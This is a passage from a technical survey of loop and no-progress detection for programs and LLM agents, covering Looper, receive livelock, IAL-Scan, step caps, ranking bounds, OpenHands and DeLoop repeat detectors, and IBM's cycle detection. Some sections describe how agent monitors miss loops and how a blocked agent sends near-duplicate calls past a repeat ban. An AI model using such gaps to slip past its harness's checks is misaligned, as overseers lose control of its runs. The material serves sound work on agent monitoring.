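Burnim, Jalbert and colleagues (2009), in *Looper*, look for such sets in programs that have already stopped responding. Their first example is this loop, in which `% 10` keeps only the last digit:

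```
while x != 3 and y > 0:
    x = (x * x + 2) % 10
    y = y + 1
```

Suppose that x is 8 and y is 52 when Looper starts watching. The next value of x is the last digit of 66, which is 6, and the one after that is the last digit of 38, which is 8 again. Looper follows each pass and works out a general rule for it:

1. Whenever x = 8 and y > 0, the loop runs once more, x becomes 6, and y grows by one.
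2. Whenever x = 6 and y > 0, the loop runs once more, x becomes 8, and y grows by one.

After the first pass, Looper uses a solver, a program that checks logical statements, to test whether rule 1 always leads to a state in which rule 1 applies again. It doesn't, because x is now 6. After the second pass, the solver can confirm that each rule always leads to a state covered by the other. The loop therefore never leaves the states in which x is 6 or 8 and y is positive, so it never ends.

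The proof assumes that numbers can grow without limit. In Java, an ordinary whole number that passes 2,147,483,647 wraps round to a negative value, so the loop would eventually stop. The researchers reported such loops anyway because these loops are very likely to be bugs.

Looper proved that the loops in all three of its test cases were infinite, and it gave no false warnings. One loop, in the text editor jEdit, had the same cause as the bug in `grep`: a search for the start of a line matches an empty piece of text, so the search position never moves. But jEdit also adds each match to a list, so Jolt's comparison of whole states would miss the loop. Looper found that the list did not affect whether the loop continued and left it out of the proof.

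Looper succeeded on three loops, the only ones that the researchers could both reproduce and trace, which is little evidence of how often the method works. Each proof took less than a second, but recording the program's steps slowed the program by a factor of up to 10,000. Looper also usually fails when a loop never ends because of changes that each pass makes to linked data structures. No such tool can be complete, because there is no general procedure for deciding whether a program ends, even for some restricted types of program that use only simple arithmetic.

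### Network overload and delivered output

Infinite loops are faults in a program's logic, but a program can also stop making progress because it has too much work. *Eliminating Receive Livelock in an Interrupt-driven Kernel* (Mogul and Ramakrishnan, 1996) studies computers that receive data from a network in small units called packets. Each arrival triggers an interrupt, which makes the processor stop its other work and store the packet in a queue. A lower-priority part of the system then takes packets from the queue and passes them to an application or another computer.

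If packets arrive fast enough, the processor spends all its time handling interrupts. Nothing empties the queue, so it fills up and the system discards the packets it has just spent time receiving. The researchers call this receive livelock. Unlike a dead state, receive livelock ends when the load drops.

They define throughput as the rate at which the system delivers packets "to their ultimate consumers". In their test of a computer that forwarded packets through a filtering program, throughput peaked at about 2,000 packets a second and fell to zero when packets arrived at about 6,000 a second. Without the filter, throughput peaked at about 4,700 packets a second. A monitor that counted interrupts or processor use would have shown the filtering computer as busiest when it was delivering nothing.

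The remedy is to limit how much new work the system accepts. When a queue fills up or later stages stop making progress, the system turns off interrupts for arriving packets and finishes those it already has. While the load remains high, it collects new packets by polling, alternating between sending and receiving.

For an agent, tool calls and pages opened correspond to interrupts, and finished parts of the task correspond to delivered packets. The comparison is weaker for tasks without regular units of output, because an agent may read for an hour before it writes the first useful paragraph of a report, while a healthy network under load delivers packets every second.

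### Applying these methods to agents

MaceMC depends on a written definition of a good state. A coding agent often has one, such as "all the tests pass". For a task without one, such as the market summary, the harness could not check whether a continuation had succeeded.

The method also depends on returning to earlier states. A harness can save and restore an agent's history and files if the agent works only inside an isolated copy of a computer. It can't unsend an email, and a website may not respond as it did an hour ago. Running repeated continuations is also slow. If each of the 14 tests in the earlier example used 20 continuations of 50 steps, the search could need 14,000 agent steps, or about 19 hours at five seconds a step. That might be worthwhile for diagnosing a failure afterwards, but hardly for deciding whether to stop a run. Testing only the current state would take up to 1,000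 steps.

Looper's proofs carry over least well to language model agents. They rely on code that determines what happens next, whereas a language model can produce almost any action from any history. We can therefore prove that an agent will never leave a set of states only when something outside the model prevents it from leaving, for example when the agent has deleted the only copy of a file it needs.

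Trace A has no such barrier. Its states are all transient because the agent could look in the other folder at any time. If a harness continued the run twenty times from round 4, all twenty continuations might edit the same file again because they would share the same history. That would be a good reason to stop the agent or give it new information, though it would not show that the task was impossible.

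## Checking whether an agent's program can run forever: IAL-Scan and a ranking theorem

A language model's output can't be predicted exactly, but the harness around the model is ordinary code that a developer can inspect before the agent runs. The developer can assume the worst case, that the model always chooses to continue, and check whether the harness would still end the run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that does this for agents written in Python. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop", a cycle of model calls, tool calls or other agent steps with no effective limit.

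The first example comes from a project called Bisheng. Its code calls a model in a loop that continues as long as the model's reply requests a tool. When the model requests a web search, the code adds the request to the message history and calls the model again with the updated history. The loop ends only if the model stops requesting tools. The code does contain a `break`, the Python command for leaving a loop, but it only leaves an inner loop that goes through the list of requested tools.

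### From source code to a graph

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that supplies much of the harness. Frameworks make loops hard to find because the code may not contain a visible one. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, a documentation page for the framework LangGraph, gives an example in which one line leads from step a to step b and another leads from b back to a. IAL-Scan handles eight frameworks and works in five stages:

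1. It translates the code into one common representation, which lists the model and tool calls, the conditions that control repetition, the updates to stored data, and the limits and exits. A `while` loop in one project and a routing rule in another become the same kind of entry.
2. It builds a dependence graph. The nodes include costly calls, loop conditions and updates that make the history grow. The edges show how execution can pass between them, including transitions that the framework makes behind the scenes.
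3. It finds the strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. In Bisheng, the loop condition, the model call and the history update form such a group. IAL-Scan ignores exits at this stage, since they concern how the repetition might stop.
4. It discards groups that the agent can't reach or that do nothing costly, along with familiar harmless patterns such as fetching a list page by page.
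5. It works out what decides whether each remaining loop continues, and checks whether a limit covers the whole path. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.

A language model then reads an excerpt of the code for each remaining case. It can remove an alert but can't add one.

### Limits in the wrong place

The last stage matters because a program can contain a limit and still run forever. Hou and colleagues mention a turn limit on an inner agent that leaves an outer evaluation loop unbounded. Suppose that a writing agent drafts a report, and a second model either accepts the draft or returns comments:

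```
accepted = False
comments = ""
while not accepted:
    draft = run(writer, comments, max_turns=10)
    accepted, comments = evaluate(draft)
```

According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's agent library, a run that exceeds `max_turns` ends with an error. But the limit applies to each run separately, and the count restarts with each draft. If the writer needs eight turns per draft and the evaluator rejects a hundred drafts, the writer takes 800 turns without exceeding its limit of ten.

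The writer, its tools, the evaluator and the outer loop can all reach one another, so they form one strongly connected component. A checker that only looked for a limit somewhere in that component would wrongly approve the program. Limiting the outer loop to five passes would fix the program, because the writer could then take at most 50 turns.

A limit can also fail because something keeps resetting it. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) study workflows in which a failed step can send work back to an earlier step and restore the attempts that step had used. They warn that if each step has its own repair budget, two steps can keep repairing each other forever without either budget running out. They instead use a single repair counter for the whole run, which nothing resets. If it allows R repair rounds, the run makes at most R + 1 times the number of attempts allowed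 in one round. For example, three steps with four attempts each allow 12 attempts per round, so a run with two repair rounds makes at most 3 × 12 = 36 attempts.

### What IAL-Scan found

Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 projects containing about 33 million lines of Python. The first five stages left 340 candidates, and the language model reduced these to 74 alerts. Reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. All six false alarms involved limits that were hard to find, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

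The most common fault, with 17 cases, was retrying without a limit. Another confirmed case was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty answer, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again, repeating this until the answer is not empty.

"Confirmed" means the reviewers read the code and agreed that no strong limit covered the loop. They didn't run the agents to see whether any got stuck, so the study doesn't show how often these faults cause trouble in practice.

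The precision also depends heavily on the language model that filters the candidates in the last step. Without it, all 340 candidates would have become alerts, and only 20% would have been correct. In two more runs on the same candidates, the model kept 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases. A smaller model kept only 41.

Recall is harder to judge. The researchers also gave the task to a general coding agent, which found 50 of the 68 cases, and to a model that read files one at a time, which found 23. Together, these two found seven real faults that IAL-Scan had missed, so IAL-Scan found 68 of 75 known faults, or about 91%. However, this comparison covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so it does not count any faults IAL-Scan missed in the other 6,285.

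Checking only an agent's configuration file would be simpler but less reliable. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, tested a tool that looks for faults such as an agent having no way to finish. When the tool read the configuration alone, 54% of its warnings were correct, compared with 96–100% when it also read the Python code.

### Stopping without progress

Hou and colleagues exclude "purely semantic no-progress behavior" from their study. IAL-Scan would report nothing for trace A, where the tests load the wrong file, if the harness had a limit of 40 tool calls.

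A step cap ends every run, even if the agent never declares itself finished, because the harness counts the steps and stops at the limit. Liu proves this for a formal model of agents, assuming that each model or tool call eventually returns. The cap also limits the cost, so if each step costs at most one cent, a run capped at 20 steps costs at most 20 cents.

Such a proof is a ranking argument, but the quantity that falls is the remaining budget. After four rounds, the agents in traces A and B have each made eight tool calls and have 32 left, although one has fixed every test and the other has fixed none. Bhardwaj and colleagues saw the same problem in one of their own loops. On every run, the agent returned empty output, so the loop used all its attempts and then stopped, as they had proved it would.

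They also use a no-progress window, which stops the loop if a chosen measure hasn't changed in the last w attempts. With a window of three and a cap of ten attempts, a loop that is stuck from the start stops after three. But any change in the measure lets the loop continue, so a loop in which the number of failing tests alternates between 3 and 4 would run for all ten attempts.

A cap can also be far too high for easy tasks. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, had one model answer 60 questions and revise its answers for six rounds using a second model's criticism. Stopping after the first draft would have used 86% fewer tokens with no detectable loss of quality.

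### A bound on the expected time

To estimate how long a healthy run should take, we need a measure of distance from the goal and some idea of how often the agent reduces it. Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, prove a theorem of this kind for agents that share information through calls between pairs. A language model proposes each call, and a separate program permits or rejects it. Each state has a rank, a whole number that is zero exactly when the agents have reached their goal. The theorem has three conditions:

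- In every state short of the goal, there is a permitted call that is certain to lower the rank.
- Whatever has happened so far, the model proposes that call at the next step with probability at least ε, where ε is greater than zero.
- No other permitted call and no rejected proposal raises the rank.

The expected number of steps to the goal is then at most the starting rank divided by ε.

Suppose three agents each know one secret and need to learn the other two. In a call, both agents share everything they know. The rank can be the total number of secrets the agents are missing, which starts at 3 × 2 = 6. An agent that lacks a secret can always call the secret's original owner, and agents never forget, so the first and third conditions hold. If ε is 0.2, the average wait for a rank-lowering call is at most 1/0.2 = 5 steps. The rank can fall at most six times, so the expected total is at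 most 6 × 5 = 30 steps. One call can supply several missing secrets, and three rank-lowering calls are always enough, so the bound drops to 3 × 5 = 15 steps.

The bound applies to the average number of steps, so it would make a poor cutoff. If each useful call lowered the rank by only one and had a probability of exactly 0.2, about 43% of runs would need more than 30 steps, and about 1% would need more than 60.

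The second condition is stronger than a fairness assumption because ε sets a minimum rate for the useful call. Nasiri and colleagues had not yet tested their design in practice and don't claim that the bound holds for language model agents in general.

### Testing the conditions on trace A

The obvious rank for trace A is the number of failing tests, which stays at one. None of the four edits raises it, as the third condition requires. But the first condition fails, because no single step is certain to lower it. Editing the file can't affect the tests, and finding the old copy in the other folder doesn't fix anything by itself.

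A finer rank could count that discovery as progress. If the latest edit is correct, the rank could be 2 until the agent finds the old copy, 1 until the tests load the right file, and 0 once they pass. But only someone who already knew the cause of the failure could define this rank, so a monitor could not use it.

Even with the finer rank, nobody knows ε. If the agent had a 0.2 chance of looking in the other folder in each round, it would fail to look there four times in a row with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so four failed rounds are weak evidence that ε is below 0.2.

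The larger difficulty is that ε must hold after every possible history, and earlier failures may make the agent more likely to return to the same file. Suppose the chance of looking in the other folder starts at 0.2 and halves after each round. It never reaches zero but eventually falls below any positive ε, so the theorem doesn't apply. About 65% of such agents would never look in the other folder.

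### Agents that undo their own work

Coding agents can also violate the third condition, because an edit can break something that worked. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step as agents worked on software bugs, and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. Across six combinations of model and benchmark, in 3–31% of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent broke it and then repaired it. In another 1–8%, the agent broke it and never repaired it. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) found five failed runs in which the agent had produced exactly the reference solution and later destroyed it.

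Such setbacks can greatly lengthen a run. Suppose the rank starts at its maximum of 6 and each step has a 0.2 chance of lowering it by one. If nothing raises the rank, the average run takes 30 steps. If each step below the maximum also has a 0.2 chance of raising the rank by one, the average is 105 steps, and if the chance of a rise is 0.4, the average is 600.

A harness can prevent such rises by saving the version with the fewest failing tests and returning to it whenever an edit increases that number. When Kim and colleagues resubmitted the five lost solutions, all of them passed. But they had identified those versions by comparing them with the reference solution, which a harness doesn't have during a real task. It would have to rely on the tests it can run, which may miss some faults.

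Returning to the best version can also make the first condition fail. If a repair needs one edit that breaks some tests and a second that restores them, the agent can't finish it when the harness undoes every edit that raises the number of failing tests. The harness could treat both edits as one step and run the tests only after the second, but this would require a way to identify which edits belong together.

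The theorem also covers only the time until the agent first reaches the goal, and the agent may not recognise when it has. Cim and colleagues studied two models most closely. In those models' successful runs, the median share of steps taken after the first correct version ranged from 35% to 60% across models and benchmarks. Many of these steps were checks, some of which are necessary because the agent can't see the hidden tests.

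*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) shows that attackers can also cause waste deliberately by lengthening an agent's chain of tool calls. In its experiments, this raised the cost of a query by a factor of up to 658 while the task still succeeded. A monitor that checks only whether the agent succeeds would miss this waste.

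## OpenHands and DeLoop: matching actions together with their results

While an agent works, a harness can look for repetition by comparing each step with the earlier ones. If it compares results as well as actions, it can distinguish a test run that gives the same failures as before from one that gives fewer. The detectors below differ in what they compare and how many repeats they allow, but most look for exact matches.

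### The stuck detector in OpenHands

OpenHands, an open platform for software agents, includes a stuck detector that is on by default. It reads the events since the user's last message and can stop the run if it finds any of five patterns:

| Pattern | What the detector looks for | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated result | The same action gives the same observation | 4 times |
| Repeated error | The same action ends in an error | 3 times |
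| Monologue | The agent sends message after message with no user input or meaningful progress | 3 messages |
| Alternation | Two different action-observation pairs take turns | 6 cycles |
| Context window errors | Errors about the context window keep recurring | No number given |

To decide whether two actions are the same, the detector compares the tool name, the content of the action and the "thought", which is the reasoning the agent writes with the call. It ignores event IDs and metrics. If an agent sends one command four times with four different explanations, the detector therefore treats them as four different actions. This seems a weakness, since models often reword their reasoning. But it can also accidentally keep the detector from flagging an agent that is polling a build, because no two checks match if the agent's thought mentions how long it has waited.

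OpenDev, a coding agent for the command line, has a simpler check. It hashes the tool name and arguments of each call and looks for repeats among the last 20 calls. Rewording the reasoning doesn't hide a repeat, but the check also counts identical calls as repeats when their results differ.

Neither detector flags trace A, because its eight tool calls all differ. The agent alternates between editing and testing, but the alternation pattern requires the same two action-observation pairs to repeat for six cycles. Trace A has only four rounds, each with a different edit.

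### DeLoop's definition of a loop

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, use a rule that needs only one repeat. They give each step t a signature

x_t = (κ(a_t), o_t),

where a_t is the tool call, o_t is the observation, and κ is a canonicalisation that evens out white space and the order of arguments. Step t is a looping action if x_t = x_i for some earlier step i. The call and the observation must both match the same earlier step, and the observations must be identical down to the last byte. A run with at least one looping action is a looping run, and the loop rate is the share of such runs.

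In one of their examples, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server and gets the position `3,0`. Later it repeats the search twice and gets `3,0` both times, because it hasn't marked that server as visited. The second and third searches are looping actions. The agent eventually marks the server, which ends the loop.

The table applies the three rules to trace A, to a version of trace B in which the agent always uses the plain test command, and to an agent polling a build that keeps returning "running":

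| Detector | Trace A | Trace B, plain command | Polling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDev | No match | Four equal hashes | Every check matches |
| OpenHands | No match | No match, because the results differ | Alarm at the fourth check, if the thoughts also match |
| Chen and colleagues | No match | No match, because the results differ | Every check after the first is a looping action |

Comparing results prevents the false match in trace B, but it doesn't help with polling, and it can't catch trace A while the rule requires exact equality. To catch it, the rule would have to ignore both the flags and the running times, or use a looser comparison such as embedding similarity or approximate matching of whole sequences. Exact equality is better suited to the researchers' main benchmark, CodeGym, which turns programming problems into small environments whose tools return short values such as `3,0`.

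### Shortened histories and forgotten actions

Chen and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 300 CodeGym tasks with up to 30 rounds each. With its full history, the agent looped in 29.0% of runs. They then set the harness to shorten any history longer than 4,096 tokens. It kept the instructions, the task and the six most recent messages, and the model summarised everything in between. The loop rate rose to 57.3%, and to 64.7% when the limit was 2,048 tokens.

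A further experiment tested whether losing the record of a completed call makes the model repeat the call. The researchers took 300 histories from just after a summary and made two versions of each, which differed only in whether they included the record of the latest completed call. Removing the record raised the share of samples in which the model repeated that call from 3.3% to 48.8%.

Forgetting does not explain all the loops, however, because the model often failed to use a record that it had. In 25.2% of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. In another 32.1%, it repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. Summaries with an explicit list of past actions didn't solve the problem, and the loop rate with one such list was 62.7%.

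The size of the effect also varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 44.0% of runs with its full history and in 43.7% with summaries. On the same tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs with its full history and in 61.9% with summaries, or 1.9 times as often. The larger reported figure of 2.9 times compares only the longer runs, in which the harness had written a summary, with all the full-history runs.

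### Whether loops cause failure

With summaries, Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of looping runs and 68% of the others. This doesn't show that loops cause failure, because a hard task can cause both. Agents that solve their task quickly also have fewer chances to repeat themselves. Looping actions made up 4.1% of the first five steps but 42.8% of steps 16 to 20, and looping runs were 10.5 actions longer on average.

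Another result from Chen and colleagues shows how misleading the correlation between repetition and failure can be. For several kinds of repetition with full history, they divided the odds of failure in runs with that repetition by the odds in runs without it. This odds ratio was 1.62 for exact loops and 2.00 for repeated calls that returned something new. The likelier explanation for these ratios is that difficult tasks need more rechecking. If the ratios measured harm from repetition, getting new information would be worse than getting none.

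Loops can help predict failure without causing it, but they add little information for Qwen3-8B. About three-quarters of its runs fail anyway, so a loop raises the expected failure rate only to 85%. Loops are more informative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed in 48% of runs with a loop and 12% of runs without one. But a harness that stopped that agent at its first loop would also end the 52% of looping runs that would otherwise succeed.

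The researchers tried stopping Qwen3-8B whenever a stuck detector fired. This saved about two steps per task, but success fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. The drop was about ten tasks in a single test, so part of it may be due to chance. Reminding the model that it was stuck didn't help either; success was 23.7%.

Looser matching would make false alarms more common. Chen and colleagues counted a call as a near-duplicate if it used the same tool as an earlier call but different arguments, and either the observation was identical or the change to the arguments was small. With full history, 76% of tasks contained at least one near-duplicate. These tasks were more likely to succeed than the rest, with an odds ratio for failure of 0.68. On CodeGym, an alarm for every near-duplicate would go off in most runs, and would be more likely to go off in successful runs than in failed ones. The agent often explores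 its environment by trying similar calls.

### Blocking repeats and training against them

Chen and colleagues tested the simplest response to an exact repeat, a blocker that refuses to run the call again and instead returns the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The average run had 14.7 steps instead of 15.0, and success was almost unchanged at 25.3%. The blocker saved tool executions, but the model still had to write each refused call, so it used slightly more tokens than without the blocker. Such a blocker would also be harmful for polling, because an agent polling a build would keep receiving the old answer "running" after the build had finished.

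The researchers' own method, DeLoop, trains the model on its loops. For each looping action, it finds the first later action in the same run that is neither a loop nor the same call. It then uses direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, to teach the model to prefer the later action in the situation where the loop occurred. Training mainly makes the looping action much less likely, while the probability of the later action falls slightly. In the server example, the model learns to prefer marking the server to searching again. The pairs come directly from the logs, so nobody has to judge which runs succeeded.

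After training on 8,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of runs instead of 57.3%. Its average run fell from 15.0 steps to 4.7, and its success rate rose from 25.1% to 25.9%. If loops caused the whole 17-point difference in failure rates, removing them from 51% of runs should have raised success by about nine points, but it rose by less than one.

The result was different for larger models. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation predicts a gain of about seven points, and success rose by 7.2 points. For Qwen3-32B, success rose by 7.1 points. Loops may therefore keep these models from solving tasks they otherwise could, while many of the tasks may be too hard for the 8B model even without loops. The match between the predicted and actual gains for the 14B model is weak evidence, because training can change more than looping. For example, at points where the original 8B agent had looped, the trained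 agent submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% before training.

An agent can also avoid loops by taking very few actions. Chen and colleagues prove a bound for an agent whose history has been summarised. Suppose each action has a probability of at least δ of being a repeat, given what the agent can see. If the agent averages at most ε looping actions per task, it can average at most ε/δ actions per task. With δ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, that is two actions. To take more actions without looping more, the agent has to get better at recognising repeats.

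In one version of the training, with a higher learning rate, which makes each update to the model larger, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and success dropped to 19.3%. The main version shortened runs but also reduced looping within them. Among steps 6 to 10, for instance, the share of looping actions fell from 22.3% to 4.1%.

Training also raised the share of repeated calls that returned new information from 29.9% to 69.8%. These repeats still became less common, falling from 10.6% to 5.8% of steps and, because runs were also much shorter, from about 1.6 to 0.3 per run. Their share rose because repeats that returned nothing new fell even faster, from about 3.7 to 0.1 per run.

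The researchers also tried a looser rule for choosing training pairs, counting observations as equal if they were at least 90% similar. The loop rate fell further, to 3.0%, but the success rate was 20.0% instead of 25.9%. A one-character difference in a result can be what the agent needs to know, as when the number of failing tests changes from 3 to 1, so it is safer to ignore a specific detail, such as the running time, than to ignore every small difference.

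### What a blocked agent does next

Qwen3-8B mostly did not reword its calls to get around the blocker. It still proposed 4.8 already executed calls per task with the blocker on, compared with 5.3 without it. This blocker acts only after the model has written the call. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested a stricter version that prevents the model from writing the same text again.

The study first measured how a record of a failed call affects the next one. Gumaan took correct tool calls and introduced typical mistakes, such as a missing argument or a misspelt tool name. For a failed call a, its error message o and the history C before the attempt, the "corrective gain" is

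G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o),

where π is the probability that the model writes that call. If the error message works as intended, the call becomes less likely and G is positive. But G was negative on average for all six models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Across four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

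Replacing the error message with the neutral text "Call recorded." preserved most of the effect. By this measure, 83% of the effect came from the text of the call in the history, where the model could copy it. More detailed error messages made no clear difference. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the error removed 76% of the effect.

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 simulated office tasks with up to six steps each. Under the standard harness, 31% of its failed calls exactly repeated an earlier failure. Preventing the model from writing the text of those calls again cut this share to 8%, but the agent solved 42% of tasks in both cases.

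To check for rewording, Gumaan also counted repeats after putting each call's arguments in a standard order. The two counts were equal under every harness, so Gumaan concluded that the model was not rewording calls to get around the ban. But this check detects only changes in order and layout, so a call with an added argument or an altered value still counts as new.

This happens in one of the study's own examples. Under the standard harness, the agent tried to write a converted distance to a file and sent the same faulty call five times. Under the ban, it sent the call once and then four more times with an extra argument called `error`, which contained pieces of the error message. All five failed. Gumaan chose this task because it had the most exact repeats, so it is not typical, but he acknowledges elsewhere that a ban can lead to near-identical calls. The study therefore shows that a blocked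 agent can produce near-duplicates, but not how often. It is also weak evidence about much larger models, because the copying effect weakened with size within each model family.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a record of an earlier call encourages or prevents a repeat, probably because they tested different kinds of calls. In Gumaan's first experiment, the mistakes were artificial, and the models were unlikely to make them before seeing them in the history. Chen and colleagues tested calls that the agent had chosen itself, so after the record was deleted, the agent still had its original reasons for choosing them. When Gumaan deleted the failed steps of the freely acting agent, the share of exact repeats also rose, from 31% to 80%. This agent always chose the most probable text, so the same history produced the same call.

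### Repeated states and repeated reasoning

*TIDE* (2026), a framework for analysing agent runs, compares states of the environment instead of observations. A cycle begins when the agent leaves a state and ends when it returns to exactly that state. An action that changes nothing also counts as a cycle. The agent counts as looping only if it immediately repeats the same cycle, with the same states and actions. The loop ratio is the number of actions in these repeated cycles divided by the total number of actions in the run.

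Suppose an agent in a maze takes ten actions, five of which are consecutive attempts to walk through the same wall. The first attempt is a cycle and the next four repeat it, so the loop ratio is 4/10, or 40%. Only the repeats count, so a single mistake does not raise the ratio.

The ratio varied widely across 17 models and five simulated environments. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes, it was 63.3% for Mistral-7B and 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Larger models generally looped less, but not always. Going from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a 30-billion-parameter one reduced the ratio from 36.7% to 5.7% in a simulated online shop but raised it from 32.0% to 37.7% in FrozenLake. An agent with a low ratio could still be inefficient.

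In a game, the simulator can report the exact state, and the agent chooses from a fixed set of moves. A coding agent's environment includes its files, so each edit in trace A creates a new state and the loop ratio is zero. The measure would also miss an agent that kept undoing its work in a different way each time, because the cycles would differ.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also examined the agent's reasoning. In this joint evaluation by government AI institutes and offices, including those of Singapore and the United Kingdom, two unnamed open models, E and F, attempted cybersecurity puzzles. The evaluators counted a "repetitive action" when an agent made the same call with the same arguments at least three times in a row, and "stagnant reasoning" when two consecutive pieces of reasoning had a word overlap above 75%. They measured overlap in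 the same way as the crude similarity check on traces A and B.

| Model | Runs with repetitive actions | Runs with stagnant reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| E | 28.9% | 55.3% |
| F | 12.4% | 3.6% |

The check that compares reasoning flags far more of Model E's runs than the check that compares calls, but it flags fewer of Model F's. A harness that used only one check could therefore miss many runs that the other would flag. The evaluators didn't test how many of the flagged runs were really stuck, so the figures don't measure precision.

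One of their examples of repetitive action was typing `HEAD NORTH` three times. In a text adventure, that could move the player three rooms forward, and a check that ignores results can't distinguish this from being stuck. In their example of stagnant reasoning, the agent repeated that it was giving up because the system wasn't responding to its calls. It was certainly stuck, but the software around the model may have been the cause.

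Model E also tended to solve more puzzles than Model F, although it repeated itself more. Model F often gave up early, which kept its repetition low. Model E tended to continue until it ran out of tokens, which happened in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark. Doubling its token limit there brought almost no improvement.

Seah and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. When they raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 for Model E, the number of distinct tool calls rose by about 142%, but the average score fell by about 39%. A monitor that counted each distinct tool call as progress would have rated the higher-temperature runs better.

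## IBM's stock-market agent: comparing the meaning of outputs

A detector that requires identical results misses trace A because the running time changes between test reports. Embedding similarity is more tolerant of such differences, because texts with related meanings usually get vectors (lists of numbers) that point in similar directions. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research tested whether embedding similarity can distinguish agents that repeat steps without making progress from agents that repeat a step for a good reason.

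### The runs and their labels

The researchers built an assistant that answers questions about the stock market. A supervisor passes work to a search agent that uses the internet and a stock agent that fetches data from Yahoo Finance. The researchers wrote 525 questions and ran each one with three versions of the agents' standing instructions, from vague to strict, which gave 1,575 trajectories.

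Each trajectory is a tree of spans. A span records one operation, such as a call to an agent or a tool, with its input, its output and its parent, the span that started it. Spans with the same parent are siblings.

The researchers labelled 57 runs, or 3.6%, as bad cycles. Some were "error cycles", which ran until they hit the framework's step limit. The others were "silent cycles", in which the agent kept regenerating information it already had and got identical outputs. The researchers labelled runs with other kinds of unnecessary steps "redundant step" and counted them as healthy.

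### Counting repeated calls

The graph method counts how often each link between a parent and a child operation occurs in a run. It flags the run if any link e has a count w(e) such that

w(e) > μ + m·σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the link counts in that run, and m is an adjustable setting.

Suppose the supervisor calls each of its two agents once, the search agent calls its search tool once, and the stock agent calls a price tool five times, for five companies. The counts are 1, 1, 1 and 5, so μ is 2 and σ is about 1.73. With m = 1.4, the best setting in the study, the threshold is 4.42, so the method flags this healthy run.

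The method would also flag the run if the stock agent called the price tool twice, or 2,000 times. When three counts are 1 and the fourth is larger, the larger one is always √3, or about 1.73, standard deviations above the mean. With m = 1.8, the method would flag none of these runs. It also misses a loop that uses every link equally often, because no count then exceeds the mean.

The call-sequence method puts the operations in order of time and counts every unbroken sequence S of three or more. It flags the run if any sequence has

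w(S) > μ + k·σ,

where μ and σ now describe the counts of all such sequences in the run. Suppose the assistant compares two companies in six steps: supervisor, stock agent, price tool, supervisor, stock agent, price tool. These steps contain nine different sequences of three or more operations. The sequence "supervisor, stock agent, price tool" occurs twice, and the other eight occur once. The mean is 1.11 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so with k = 0.5 the threshold is 1.27 and the method flags the run. It ignores the arguments of the calls, so it can't detect that the second lookup concerned a different company.

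### Comparing outputs

The similarity method embeds the output of each span and compares siblings using the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(v_i, v_j) = (v_i · v_j) / (‖v_i‖ ‖v_j‖).

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The method flags the run if the cosine between any two siblings is above a threshold φ, which worked best at 0.85.

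Comparing only siblings saves computation. Thirty spans form 435 pairs, but if they fall into five groups of six siblings, only 75 pairs need comparing. George and colleagues expect this restriction to miss little repetition, because if two tool calls in different parts of the tree return similar content, the agents that made them will probably return similar content too. If one agent makes all the calls, there is no saving, because the calls are then all siblings.

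The hybrid method first looks for a repeated sequence of calls. If it finds one, it computes the similarities and flags the run only if the content is also repetitive. It uses k = 0.5 and a slightly lower similarity threshold of 0.83.

### How often each method was right

The table gives the best result for each method. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low. The hybrid's counts follow from its rounded precision and recall.

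| Method | Bad cycles found, of 57 | False alarms, of 1,518 healthy runs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 25 | 525 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Call sequence | 50 | 114 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Similarity | 52 | 267 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Hybrid | about 49 | about 30 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The graph method performed poorly at every setting. With m = 1.2, it missed only one of the 57 bad cycles but raised 1,179 false alarms. With m = 1.8, it missed 49 and still raised 240 false alarms.

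The hybrid flags only runs that the call-sequence method also flags, so adding the similarity check can only remove flags. It removed about 84 of the call-sequence method's 114 false alarms and lost about one real cycle. This works because the two checks mostly make different mistakes. Similarity alone flags 18% of healthy runs, so about 20 of the 114 false alarms would have remained if the two methods' errors were unrelated. About 30 remained, which is not much higher.

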